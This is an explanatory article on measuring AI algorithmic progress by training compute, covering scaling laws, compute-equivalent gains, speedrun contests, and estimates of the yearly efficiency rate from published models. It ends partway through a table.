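# Measuring algorithmic progress by compute, and what that means for governing AI hardware

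## Why algorithms are compared by the compute they need

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods used to build AI models, as distinct from growth in the number or speed of chips. Researchers usually measure it by the reduction in compute needed to reach the same capability. If a new training method produces an equally capable model with half the compute, it counts as twice as efficient. Hernandez and Brown (2020) argued for this measure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* while working at OpenAI. They took the idea from classical computer science, where researchers had long ranked algorithms by the number of steps each one needs.

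### Sorting a list and training a model

Sorting shows the older practice at its cleanest. Insertion sort takes each item in turn and slides it into place among the items already in order, and for a list of n items the number of steps grows roughly as n². Quicksort splits the list around one item, then splits each part again, and on average its steps grow as n log n. For a million items, n² is 10¹² and n log n is about 2 × 10⁷, which is fifty thousand times fewer. Both methods return the same list, so only the cost separates them. Mathematicians can even prove how much room for improvement remains: any method that works by comparing pairs of items needs, on average, at least 18.5 million comparisons to put a million shuffled items in order. (The ranking does depend on the job. On a short list, or one that is nearly in order already, insertion sort is often quicker.)

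To make a language model, developers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feed it text in small pieces called tokens. A training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next token a little better. Two training methods never produce the same model, and the two models will differ in quality. Hernandez and Brown point out that deep learning looks for approximate solutions to problems whose difficulty nobody can state precisely, so the field came to report record scores and ignore the compute needed to reach them. Scores are awkward to compare. A five-point rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% removes fewer than half of the errors, while a five-point rise from 94.99% to 99.99% removes all but one in five hundred.

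According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), one generally cannot calculate from theory how many training steps a model needs to reach a given performance on a dataset. Researchers have to train the model to find out, and the result depends on how well they chose the settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly poor settings can distort comparisons between optimizers, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each parameter at each step. Several papers had introduced optimizers reported to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues made a widely copied AdamW recipe for a small model up to twice as fast by tuning one setting. Once they had tuned every optimizer with equal care, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for their largest models,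 with 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. Much of the reported progress had come from comparing new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. The ranking also depended on the amount of training data. An optimizer called Muon was fastest with modest amounts, but two others overtook it when data was plentiful.

A model that is clearly better overall can still be worse at some tasks. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained a model named Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and trained it on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

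That experiment held compute fixed and compared quality, so its result is a gain of 7.6 points on a test, which is hard to interpret. Hernandez and Brown instead held quality fixed and measured the compute needed to reach it. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern interest in neural networks, which had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. By 2019, a newer design, EfficientNet, could reach that accuracy with 44 times less compute. People can understand a factor of 44 without knowing the test, and they can compare it with a factor from translation or the game of Go. The drawback is that someone must choose the target, and a test score is only a proxy for what a model can do.

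### Counting the calculation

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, a version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits and a scale. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one piece of arithmetic on such numbers, such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act defines the term slightly more broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model, which is different from a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second.

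For the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, two numbers are enough for an estimate. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain where the 6 comes from in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When the network processes a token, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations, adding 4 more. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, and it applies to dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

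Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 2% above the budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP that Hoffmann and colleagues report. For Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, an eighth below its reported budget.

When a model's design is secret or unusual, an estimator can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they achieved. The European Commission (2025) accepts either approach in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, and asks for accuracy within 30%. In one of its examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of one half, that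 makes about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. An error of 30% hardly matters when two methods differ by a factor of 44, but it can hide whether one published model used 1.2 times less compute than another.

### Scaling laws

The compute and quality of a finished model give a single point on a graph. To compare two methods, a researcher also wants to know what each would have produced with more compute or less, and rarely has the money to find out by training every size. Scaling laws fill in the rest. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to a series of training runs, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives its simplest form:

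L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much compute is used. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how steeply it falls. Plotting L − L∞ against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α.

The exponent tends to be small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without a floor and found an α of about 0.05 when developers divide compute optimally between model size and data. With that exponent, doubling the compute lowers the loss by a little over 3%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. An algorithmic improvement that lowers the loss only slightly can therefore save a great deal of compute.

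With one such curve for each method, researchers can choose a loss, read off how much compute each method needs to reach it, and divide one amount by the other. The exact definition of the gain builds on this ratio. Researchers still compare methods this way. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the curve of ordinary models, which write text from left to right, as the reference for models that fill in masked words. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in the field, also describes better software as a shift of the curve toward less compute.

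The curves are estimates, though, and researchers have revised them. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, matching the schedule for shrinking the training steps to the length of each run, and found that size and data should grow equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They trained Chinchilla to test this. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce one of the three methods behind this result and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The published error margins were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500. The corrected fit changed the published formula but agreed with the other two methods that size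 and data should grow equally.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the advised ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often want a smaller model instead, because it costs less each time somebody uses it. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter.

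### Other things one could count

Compute is one of several measures of efficiency, and rankings can reverse when the measure changes. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) makes this point with variants of the transformer. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in each layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count but inefficient by FLOP. The reverse is true of the Switch Transformer, which holds many blocks of parameters but sends each token through only a few. Parameter count indicates whether a model will fit in a chip's memory, but it is a poor guide to how much compute was used to train the model. The European Commission's example of a model trained with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP has one billion parameters, while Chinchilla has 70 billion and took less compute to train.

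Comparing algorithms by the data they need is a more interesting alternative, since a method that learns from less text or fewer images would be valuable wherever examples are scarce. But a method that saves a lot of data may save much less compute. Hernandez and Brown split their efficiency gains into the two parts. GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, reached AlexNet's accuracy in 11 times fewer passes through the training images, but each pass took over twice the compute, so the overall saving was 4.3 times. An early version of a later network, ShuffleNet, needed only 3.8 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each took far less compute, so it saved 21 times overall. GoogLeNet therefore made better use of data but needed about five times as much compute as ShuffleNet.

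Training time matters to the people waiting for training to finish, and it captures delays that a FLOP count misses. But it also depends on the chip, the software and the programmer's skill. Dehghani and colleagues add that developers can game training time by choosing settings that bring quick early progress but level off at a worse final result. The fastest method to reach one level of quality may be the slowest to reach a slightly higher one, or may never reach it. The same problem can arise when methods are compared by FLOP, because it comes from using a single quality target.

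The dollar price of training is the right measure for a buyer but a poor one for judging an algorithm, because it also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the hardware. In a public contest called DAWNBench, entrants cut the price of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown had found only a tenfold reduction in FLOP for the same target, over about four years. Energy has a similar drawback. *A framework for measuring the training efficiency of a neural architecture* (2024) defines efficiency as accuracy per unit of energy, which relates directly to environmental impact, but the ratio changes with the size of the network, the rule for when to stop training and how energy is measured. The paper proposes averaging over a series of experiments to address this.

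Measuring researcher time would show how much effort it takes to find a better method, rather than to use one. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A similar account for AI would show whether ideas are getting harder to find. Compute figures don't show this, since they normally cover the final training run and leave out the failed experiments before it.

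Compute is an imperfect measure even of the training run. A FLOP count ignores the time that chips spend fetching numbers from memory or waiting for an earlier step to finish. Sparse networks, which skip much of the arithmetic, can cut the theoretical count by orders of magnitude, but Dehghani and colleagues note that their speed improves far less. The usual count also treats low-precision and high-precision operations as equal, so it misses the savings from using lower precision. For such reasons, *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) uses training time as its main measure and recommends that researchers report several measures together.

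Compute still became the usual choice, largely because researchers can calculate it after the fact. Prices change and old chips go out of use, but anyone who knows a network's design and the amount of its training data can work out the FLOP years later, whichever machine was used. Compute was also scarce. Hernandez and Brown report that it typically limited their research more than memory or communication between chips did. Scaling laws then showed a regular relation between compute and model quality, which let researchers estimate the compute needed even for training runs that nobody had carried out.

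Comparing algorithms by compute also puts hardware and algorithmic progress in the same unit, because chips supply FLOP and better algorithms save them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two steps: hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. In such accounts, a better network design is equivalent to extra chips. This equivalence is convenient for forecasters but awkward for governments that hope to control AI by controlling chips, if better algorithms can make up for the hardware they withhold. Unlike chips, though, algorithmic ideas cost almost nothing to copy, may work only at certain scales, and can't be stopped at a border.

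## How the compute saving from a better algorithm is defined

At a single level of quality, the compute saving is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new method needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general definition, which lets this ratio change with the size of the run. It defines the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a new method B over an old method A, the reference algorithm, as a function f(C). For every amount of compute C, B must perform as well with compute C/f(C) as A does with C. If A needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss and B needs 2.5 × 10²¹, then f(10²²) = 4.

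"Method" here means everything about training except the amount of compute, including the network's design, the optimizer, and how the budget is split between parameters and data. When people call a method "four times as efficient", they are giving the value of f at one compute budget, which Gundlach and colleagues call a CEG multiplier. That number describes the whole function only if the gain is the same at every scale, and for some important methods the gain seems to grow with compute.

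Researchers seldom have models trained with both methods at every size. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), an earlier source of the framework, explains how to use published results instead. It compares a small model that uses the new technique with a larger model that performs worse without it, choosing models that are otherwise as similar as possible. If the small model took 10²¹ FLOP to train and the large one 10²², the gain is at least 10. This is a lower bound because the old method would need more than 10²² FLOP to match the small model. With old-method models at several sizes, researchers can fit a scaling law to estimate how much more.

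### Effective compute

The same gain can also be expressed through a run's effective compute, which is the compute the old method would have needed to get the same result. With a constant gain of 4, a run of 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²² FLOP. If the gain varies with scale, it is a function f of the old method's compute, so the effective compute E of a run that uses K physical FLOP is the solution of E = K · f(E).

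*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the effective training compute of GPT-4 at 100,000 to a million times that of GPT-2, a model about four years older. This figure is a calculation, since nobody has trained GPT-2's design at that scale. The paper also warns that because compute and algorithms complement each other, one can't work out what a huge increase in only one of them would achieve. An effective FLOP is always defined relative to a particular older method, so two effective-compute figures with different baselines can't be compared directly, just as prices in the dollars of different years can't. This is a problem for any law that would use effective compute as a trigger.

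On a graph of capability against compute, a constant gain moves the whole curve to the left. Epoch AI points out that one can read this shift horizontally, as less compute for the same capability, or vertically, as more capability for the same compute. A result that used to take 10²² FLOP now takes 2.5 × 10²¹, and a developer who still uses 10²² FLOP gets a result that used to take 4 × 10²².

The upward reading usually looks much less impressive. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with modern transformers, the reducible loss (the part above the floor) fell in proportion to C^(−0.093). Quadrupling the effective compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 4^(−0.093), or 0.88, which cuts it by about 12%. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage because it includes the floor, which they set at 1.9 and which doesn't change. If we extend their curve to 10²² FLOP, far beyond their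 runs, the total loss falls from about 2.68 to 2.58, or less than 4%.

Because the curve is so flat, converting a ratio of losses to a ratio of compute means raising it to the power 1/0.093, or nearly 11. Cutting the reducible loss by 1% is therefore equivalent to using about 11% more compute.

Errors grow in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues note that Hoffmann's team, using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, found an exponent of 0.154. With that exponent, a 12% fall in reducible loss would count as only a 2.3-fold gain. A gain calculated from a difference in loss and a fitted curve is therefore no more reliable than the curve's exponent. Where the budget allows, it is safer to train models with both methods to the same loss and compare the FLOP used.

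### AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target

Hernandez and Brown did it this way for image classifiers. They re-ran most of the well-known designs from public code, largely with the suggested settings, and recorded how many passes through the 1.28 million training images each one needed to match AlexNet. Their AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion FLOP per image. EfficientNet took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of images cancels out, which leaves

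(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

Spread over 2012 to 2019, this means that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 16 months.

The compute saving was certainly large, but the second digit of the 44 is unreliable because the figure depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes and gained only 0.3 points in the other 28. If its creators had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a gain of 30. The newer networks were sensitive to the training settings too. Many of them first reached the target at exactly the 31st pass, when the training program cut the learning rate (the size of its adjustments) by a factor of ten. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often raised the measured efficiency by two to four times, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

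The pace was nearly the same for a higher target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, where the halving time was 17 months. Progress in translation was faster. Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Three years later, the first transformer matched its quality a fifth of the way through a training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a 61-fold gain. Hernandez and Brown also found an 8-fold gain in the game of Go and a 5-fold gain in the video game Dota, but these came from single research groups over a year or less, so they are weak evidence about a whole field.

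Fixing an old target leaves out any progress made before somebody first reached it, so the 44-fold saving excludes whatever made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown suspect that this excluded progress is larger than the progress measured. They suggest that DQN, an early game-playing method, could easily have needed 1,000 or more times as much compute to match AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at Go. The old target also puts newer networks at a disadvantage, because their designers were aiming well above 79.1%. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching that accuracy.

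A gain measured at an old target also may not apply to the largest models of the day. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest training runs grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by 25, the efficiency gain measured at AlexNet's accuracy up to 2018. By effective compute they meant the compute it would have taken to scale up 2012 models, with more data, more parameters and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". The estimate holds only if the gain was as large for runs thousands of times bigger than AlexNet's, which took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and they had no measurement of that. They called this part of their work more speculative than the rest, though they thought 25 was probably too low.

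### Races against the clock

Public contests now apply the fixed-target method continuously. The best documented is the NanoGPT speedrun. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) gives its rules and records. Contestants get eight Nvidia H100 chips and must train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on unseen text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They may change almost anything except the stream of tokens, and they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

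In May 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2 in a 45-minute training run. A better learning rate and a newer way of encoding word positions cut the time to 31.4 minutes, and the Muon optimizer cut it to 24.9. By early 2025 the record was about three minutes, and by October 2026 it was 39.9 seconds. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) then reported a run of 6.7 seconds. Its method gives the network hints that a program retrieves using n-grams, short sequences of consecutive tokens. This one idea made training six times as fast, a bigger speedup than all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined.

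AlgoPerf, a contest run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is stricter about what entrants may change. It fixes the networks and datasets for several tasks, such as translation and image recognition, and measures how long each entrant's training algorithm takes to reach each task's performance target on identical hardware. An algorithm has to do well across all the tasks, which makes it harder to win with a trick that suits one small language model.

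Time on fixed hardware is the number of FLOP divided by the FLOP per second that the chips achieve. A contestant can win by doing less arithmetic or by doing the same arithmetic faster, but only the first is a compute-equivalent gain. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) tried to separate the two by using AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each speedrun record. Nearly all of the speed-up came from less arithmetic, and changes to the network's design contributed most. Faster arithmetic added a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest up to that point, before the records of autumn 2026. Gundlach also treats the contest's total gain of roughly 30-fold as a stand-in for all the progress since GPT-2 appeared in 2019, which gives a gain of about 1.6 times a year.

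Jordan's own figures allow a rough check. Between the 45-minute run and the three-minute run, the training text shrank from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, while the time fell by a factor of 15. If the work per token stayed about the same, faster arithmetic accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.1.

This net figure hides a good deal of engineering. Upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, was alone enough to cut one record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, nearly a factor of 1.1. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* credits engineering with about 9 of the 28 seconds saved by the 2025 improvements it lists. Other changes probably slowed the chips down but reduced the arithmetic. Programmers had also already heavily optimized the software used for the 2024 starting point. For 2019 to 2024, Gundlach compares the cost of training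 the largest GPT-2 with that of Karpathy's later replication. Allowing for cheaper chips and fewer FLOP leaves a factor of a little over two for better use of the hardware, but the prices and data sizes are so uncertain that the true gain could be close to nothing or several times larger.

The measured time also excludes the roughly five minutes before a run when a compiler translates the program into instructions for the chips. Contestants found an option that used about 25 minutes of this uncounted time to shorten training by three seconds, and Jordan banned it. As the runs shrink to a few seconds, loading data takes up more of the total, which is why Gundlach recommends that future comparisons measure FLOP and data instead.

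One branch of the speedrun counts training steps rather than seconds. Contestants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting values and some other settings. The network stays the same, so compute falls roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents cut the human record of 2,990 steps to 2,930, using about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. The compute-equivalent gain of 2% doesn't account for the compute used in those runs. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* listed a best AI result of 2,726 steps, and its percentages imply that people had reached 2,600 by then.

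Jordan acknowledges that some of the tricks probably won't carry over to bigger models, but scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of commonsense reasoning for $233. Karpathy's replication had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the size used in the contest, the same recipe was about 3.5 times as fast as the starting point. The two comparisons use different targets, but they fit Gundlach's finding that the speedrun's gains are slightly larger for small models.

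Karpathy has since set GPT-2's score on a group of 22 tests as a target. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026 that he could train a model to beat it in three hours for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. This 600-fold fall in cost partly reflects seven years of better and cheaper chips, so it is not a compute-equivalent gain.

### Plateaus, untuned baselines and crossing curves

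The compute saving is defined by how much compute the old method would need to match the new one, and sometimes no amount is enough. In Hernandez and Brown's runs, VGG-11, an image network from 2014, needed 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so it was less efficient at that target. But VGG-11 went on to reach 86.8%, while AlexNet stopped at about 79%. For any target between those two figures, the gain is undefined because AlexNet, as they trained it, never reaches the target.

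Scaling laws can produce the same gap. If the old method's loss levels off at 2.0 and the new method's at 1.8, no amount of compute will get the old method to 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this by giving all their models the same floor, reasoning that it depends on the text and not on the network. When they fitted each design separately, the floors did come out close to 1.9, but assuming a shared floor guarantees a finite answer however far the curves are extended. Even a finite answer may be useless. Matching a modern system by brute-force search would take an astronomical amount of compute, and in such cases Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve instead of quoting a factor.

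Untuned baselines are a more ordinary and probably more common problem. Before transformers, the usual design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from a respected 2017 study, which recommended dropout, a technique that switches off parts of the network at random during training. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On their fitted LSTM curve, extended somewhat below the range they fitted, reaching the lower loss takes about eight times as much compute as reaching the higher one. If they had used dropout as the study recommended, the transformer would have looked far better by comparison. They warn that more tuning might improve the LSTM further, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly studied how to scale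 LSTMs.

It isn't obvious which baseline is right. Running the old method as people ran it at the time measures overall progress in practice, including better tuning. Giving it the best settings now known isolates what the new design adds. Hernandez and Brown mixed the two approaches, training AlexNet with its original learning-rate schedule but with what they understood to be better starting values. AlgoPerf makes tuning part of the contest. Entrants either get a limited number of trials to find good settings or must submit a program that tunes itself during the timed run.

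A baseline can also look bad because its parts don't fit together. To find out what each modern component contributes, Gundlach and colleagues replaced components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains for four of them predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as one with all four older parts. When they built that older version and compared the fitted curves, the gain was only 1.33. They liken this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. (Comparing two individual training runs instead of the fitted curves gave 2.7, so even this measurement depends heavily on how one makes it.)

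When two methods' curves cross, f(C) is still defined, but it is below 1 on one side of the crossing and above 1 on the other. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, where the LSTM's reducible loss of 39.7 · C^(−0.067) equals the transformer's of 86.2 · C^(−0.093). Below that point the LSTM would be the better algorithm. This crossing may not exist in practice, because Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curves only from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward, and a slight change in either exponent would move it a long way. They do take seriously the possibility that some methods may do worse than the standard one in small runs and better in large ones. Researchers usually test new ideas in small runs to save compute, so they would discard such a method.

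## Estimates of the yearly rate from published models

Re-runs and speedruns compare methods under controlled conditions, but mostly with small models. To estimate a yearly rate for the whole field, researchers use models that developers have already released. Epoch AI says they need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers often keep training compute secret. Capability is hard to track for long because the best models soon get close to full marks on any one benchmark, which makes it hard to compare them by score.

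One way to estimate a rate from such data is to pick a capability level and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. If the first model to reach some score took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and another reached it a year later with 10²³, the rate is tenfold a year. When several models have each lowered the minimum, the researcher plots their training compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and takes the slope of the best-fit line.

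The other way is to fit a formula that predicts capability from compute and release date, using every model in the dataset. The date stands in for the state of algorithms, which nobody can observe directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity growth, as the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain. The problem in both fields is that the unexplained remainder contains everything the formula left out, including errors in the data.

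### A halving time of eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the figure that most later work starts from. They gathered over 400 language models and could use 231 of them, released between 2012 and 2023. Their measure of capability was a model's loss on one of three standard collections of text. They began with the scaling law of Hoffmann's team,

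L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the floor and N and D are again parameters and training tokens. They then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, and that this bonus grows at a steady rate from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N · e^(g_N(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(g_D(Y − Y₀))

The fit gives the growth rates g_N and g_D that best match the recorded losses. Because compute is proportional to N times D, their sum is the growth rate of effective compute. In a hypothetical case where effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double three times in 24 months, or once every 8 months.

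The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a yearly reduction by a factor of 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The central figure is often rounded to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a rate of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, which matches this interval. If this result is the source, the figure governments are reading in the 2026 report describes models released up to 2023.

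Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also fitted separate rates before and after a cutoff year to see whether the pace had changed. Progress looked clearly faster after the start of 2017, but other cutoffs showed little difference, and the data were too limited to detect a modest change. When they gave the transformer its own term, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

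The paper also contains a much-quoted total, a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The period starts in 2014 because that is the year of the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute, though later work sometimes applies the total to 2012 to 2023. At a halving time of 8.4 months, the gain would be about 7,400-fold over nine years and 54,000-fold over eleven. The illustration that accompanies the total uses the median from the ten best formulas, 7.8 months, at which a 22,000-fold gain takes 9.4 years. The slightly shorter halving time and the few extra months triple the nine-year figure. Ho and colleagues call the total a naive extrapolation and note that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

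A deeper difficulty is that compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so the data contain few old methods run with a lot of compute or new methods run with very little. This makes it hard for a fitted model to separate their contributions to performance.

### Labs that differ at the same date

The formula makes efficiency depend on the date alone, as if every lab had equally good methods at any given moment. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what can go wrong. The argument is easiest to follow with the floor and the parameter term left out. Taking logarithms gives

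ln L = ln B − β ln D − βg(Y − Y₀) − βε

where g is the yearly rate and ε is how far a lab's methods are ahead of the average for their date. Nobody has data on ε, so the fit omits it. To find g, the researcher divides the fitted effect of a year, βg, by the fitted effect of data, β.

If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data, so β comes out too high and progress looks slower than it was. This could happen if good data engineering tends to go with good algorithms. The correlation could also be negative, because a lab that is already ahead with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a larger one. Progress then looks faster than it was. In simulations that used the real dataset sizes and dates, Whitfill set the true rate of data-efficiency growth at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between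 data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill also roughly estimates the size of the error. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but near 0.04 in the 2024 fit. Dividing by a number nine times too small would overstate progress ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months, which is hard to reconcile with direct measurements such as Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold saving in translation over three years. The two exponents also aren't strictly comparable, because the formula that Ho's team preferred has no floor, and a curve that falls toward zero has to be flatter than one that falls toward a floor. Dropping the floor also shrinks the fitted effect of a year, so the ratio need not change much,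 and Ho's team found that their doubling times barely changed when they restored a floor. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and it is probably far too high, but the underlying objection is still valid and applies to nearly every estimate from published models.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with part of the problem by giving each major developer its own term. They used scores from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. They converted the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Ten times as much compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, and release in the last of three periods, rather than the first, added 0.69. The efficiency gain shared across developers is therefore 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5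 times.

That gain works out to about 3.5 times a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, which is close to the older figure. But the term for the middle period was already 0.70, so the whole gain had appeared by the first half of 2024, with none after that. For the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives a gain of only 2.2, and the error margin is wide enough to include no gain at all.

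Differences between developers were much larger. By this measure, Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even among models by the same developer, the most efficient tenth used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth. So Whitfill was right that labs differ greatly at the same date. Separate terms for developers remove only the bias that comes from lasting differences between them, because a lab's methods can also change from one model to the next.

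### Many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on old Wikipedia text says little about whether a model can write software or solve a physics problem, and a single exam soon becomes too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model m has a capability C_m and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b, and that the score depends on the difference:

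score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores by 179 models. GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be compared even if they never took the same test, because models in between link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. The units are arbitrary. Zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense test, and on this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

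The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k measures how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Fitting k and b to all models at once would bring back the problem that compute and quality rise together. Instead, the team estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, where b should be constant. They had enough data for three families: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168.

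With k fixed, b for any other model is its capability minus k log F. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply F by x, where 0.168 · ln x = 0.297, which gives x = exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. So the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

An outside figure for compute growth provides a rough check on the estimate of 0.297 units a year. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year in total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, which at k = 0.168 accounts for 0.27 units. That leaves 0.28 for better algorithms and data, which is close to the estimate.

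The weak point is k, which rests on twelve models from one company. Each family on its own gives a different answer:

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
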